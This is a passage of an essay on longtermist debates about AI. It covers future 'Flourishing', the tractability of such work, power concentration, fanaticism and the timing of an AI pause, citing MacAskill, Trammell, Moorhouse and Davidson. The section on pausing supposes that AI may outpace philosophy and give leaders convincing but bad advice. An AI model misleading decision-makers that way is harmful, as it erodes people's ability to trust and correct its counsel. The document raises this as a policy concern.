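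If the goal is viatopia, the better leader may be whoever is more likely to leave behind a society that can correct its mistakes, even if their own idea of the best future is worse. Supporters of rival leaders could agree on this test more easily than on what the best future would be. But they might still disagree about who should hold power in the meantime, which MacAskill leaves open.

### Would any of it make a lasting difference?

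MacAskill and Trammell say that if the case for working on Flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would achieve. They guess that the problem of low Flourishing is about 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplied together, these guesses would make an extra unit of effort 10 to 1,000 times as valuable on Flourishing as on survival. Yet they conclude only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark", which suggests that they don't much trust the multiplication.

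They have good reasons for caution. A country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic on its own, but rules about space or digital minds usually need many countries to agree. Some of these questions won't arise until AI is much more advanced, and by then AI could do far more work on them than people can now. Early efforts may also backfire. A treaty signed today could block a better one that superintelligent advisers would have helped write. New fields also take years to build, so MacAskill and Trammell think this work is more promising if AGI is at least three years away.

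Their main reply is that preventing AI takeover once seemed just as hopeless. A decade ago there was almost nowhere to work on it, and they were skeptical themselves, but research and new organizations changed that. People could likewise begin with small versions of the later problems. Rules for asteroid mining might set a precedent for star systems, and choosing values for today's AI might teach developers how to do so for superintelligence. The AI takeover example is encouraging, but it is only one case, and people are more likely to remember speculative fields that grew than those that came to nothing.

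Moorhouse isn't confident that anything we do will matter for millions of years, but he thinks most of these problems are worth working on even if the effects fade, because they could matter enormously within our own lifetimes. This is a good argument for preventing coups and treating digital minds well, but a much weaker one for working on what happens to distant galaxies. It also doesn't depend on very good futures being rare.

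### Steady improvement or a distant target?

The participant in the thread who compared society to a drifting ship would rather look for good, stable conditions than aim at a target we'll probably miss. But an ambitious plan can be better on average even if it will probably fail. Suppose steady work would certainly raise the value of the future from 5% to 8% of what is possible, while a more ambitious plan has some chance of achieving 90% and otherwise leaves the future at 3%. The ambitious plan is better on average only if its chance of success is above about 6%.

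Moorhouse replied that nobody should aim only to maximize the chance of a great future, because that could mean giving all power to one person and hoping for the best. He treats making great futures more likely as a rule of thumb for raising expected value, and hopes that following it will usually lead to the same choices as aiming for steady improvement. Preventing concentrated power, for instance, seems wise on either approach.

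The participant then mentioned the political philosopher Gerald Gaus's problem that the nearest improvement may lie in the opposite direction from the best society. A comfortable world government might be an example if it ended war but also moral experiment. Someone who cares about both would have to compare how likely each path is to succeed and how hard it would be to turn back.

### Conflict and fanaticism

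Spreading power could make catastrophe more likely. Suppose every actor with superintelligent AI has a 1% chance of destroying civilization. If a single ruler would otherwise create a future with 5% of the possible value, the expected value is still about 5%. If ten actors who check and trade with one another would otherwise create a future with 10% of the possible value, the risk of catastrophe is nearly 10% and the expected value is about 9%. With a hundred such actors, the risk is 63% and the expected value is less than 4%. More actors can also make more threats.

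The answer may be to give many people a say in decisions while letting only a few control technology that could cause a catastrophe. MacAskill's preferred arrangements include a coalition of democracies that balance one another, a fully global project, and a leading country that divides power among its companies and has strong protections against a takeover. Any such arrangement has to keep the people who run the project from ignoring everyone else, which is the problem spreading power was meant to solve.

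A more basic worry is that fussy views encourage fanaticism. If nearly every future is close to worthless, a small chance of the best one might seem to justify a coup or a large risk of extinction. Moorhouse replies that the action with the highest expected value isn't always the right one, and MacAskill says he isn't asking anyone to abandon common sense, especially where abstract arguments recommend something harmful. These replies show that the argument doesn't commit anyone to fanaticism. They are less reassuring about a head of state who accepts the theory of value but not these limits on acting on it, because the expected-value case against seeking power is weakest for people who already have a lot of it.

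### Pause now or later?

People who accept that Flourishing is low still disagree about when to pause AI development. In the April 2026 thread, one participant was surprised that MacAskill preferred a pause after AI reaches human level. Many chances to improve the future will come early in the transition, and few people are working on them yet. An immediate pause would give researchers time to improve AI's moral reasoning and persuade companies to care about it before the first human-level systems start advising everybody.

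Davidson answered that, for these purposes, a pause might be ten times as useful once AI could do much of the research. He would choose an international pause in two years over an immediate one. But he supported efforts to make a pause more likely, called his views very tentative, and thought some other policy might work much better.

The participant asked why there could be only one pause, since an early one might set a precedent and create the mechanisms for another. He also feared that AI would improve at science and persuasion faster than at philosophy, because philosophical answers are hard to check. By the time of a late pause, AI might be giving leaders convincing but bad advice. Davidson accepted that an early pause could make a later one more likely, but worried that it would make one less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it. He thought a pause just after GPT-4 would have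 achieved almost nothing. He was also more optimistic about AI's progress in philosophy, because philosophy needs only thought, while science has to wait for experiments.

Their disagreement depends heavily on how an early pause would affect a later one. Suppose an early pause is worth 1, a later one is worth 10, and the later one has a 30% chance of happening if there is no early pause. The expected benefit without an early pause is then 3. With an early pause, the total is 5 if the chance of a later one rises to 40%, and 2.5 if it falls to 15%. So even if Davidson is right that a later pause is ten times better, pausing early is worthwhile unless it cuts the chance of a later pause by more than ten percentage points.

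MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposed giving countries a reason to pause AI development. Those that verifiably stopped could send delegates to an international convention to draft treaties on the control of AI, the protection of democracy, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Countries would have to join before any of them had an irreversible lead, because a state that expected to win outright would have little reason to attend.
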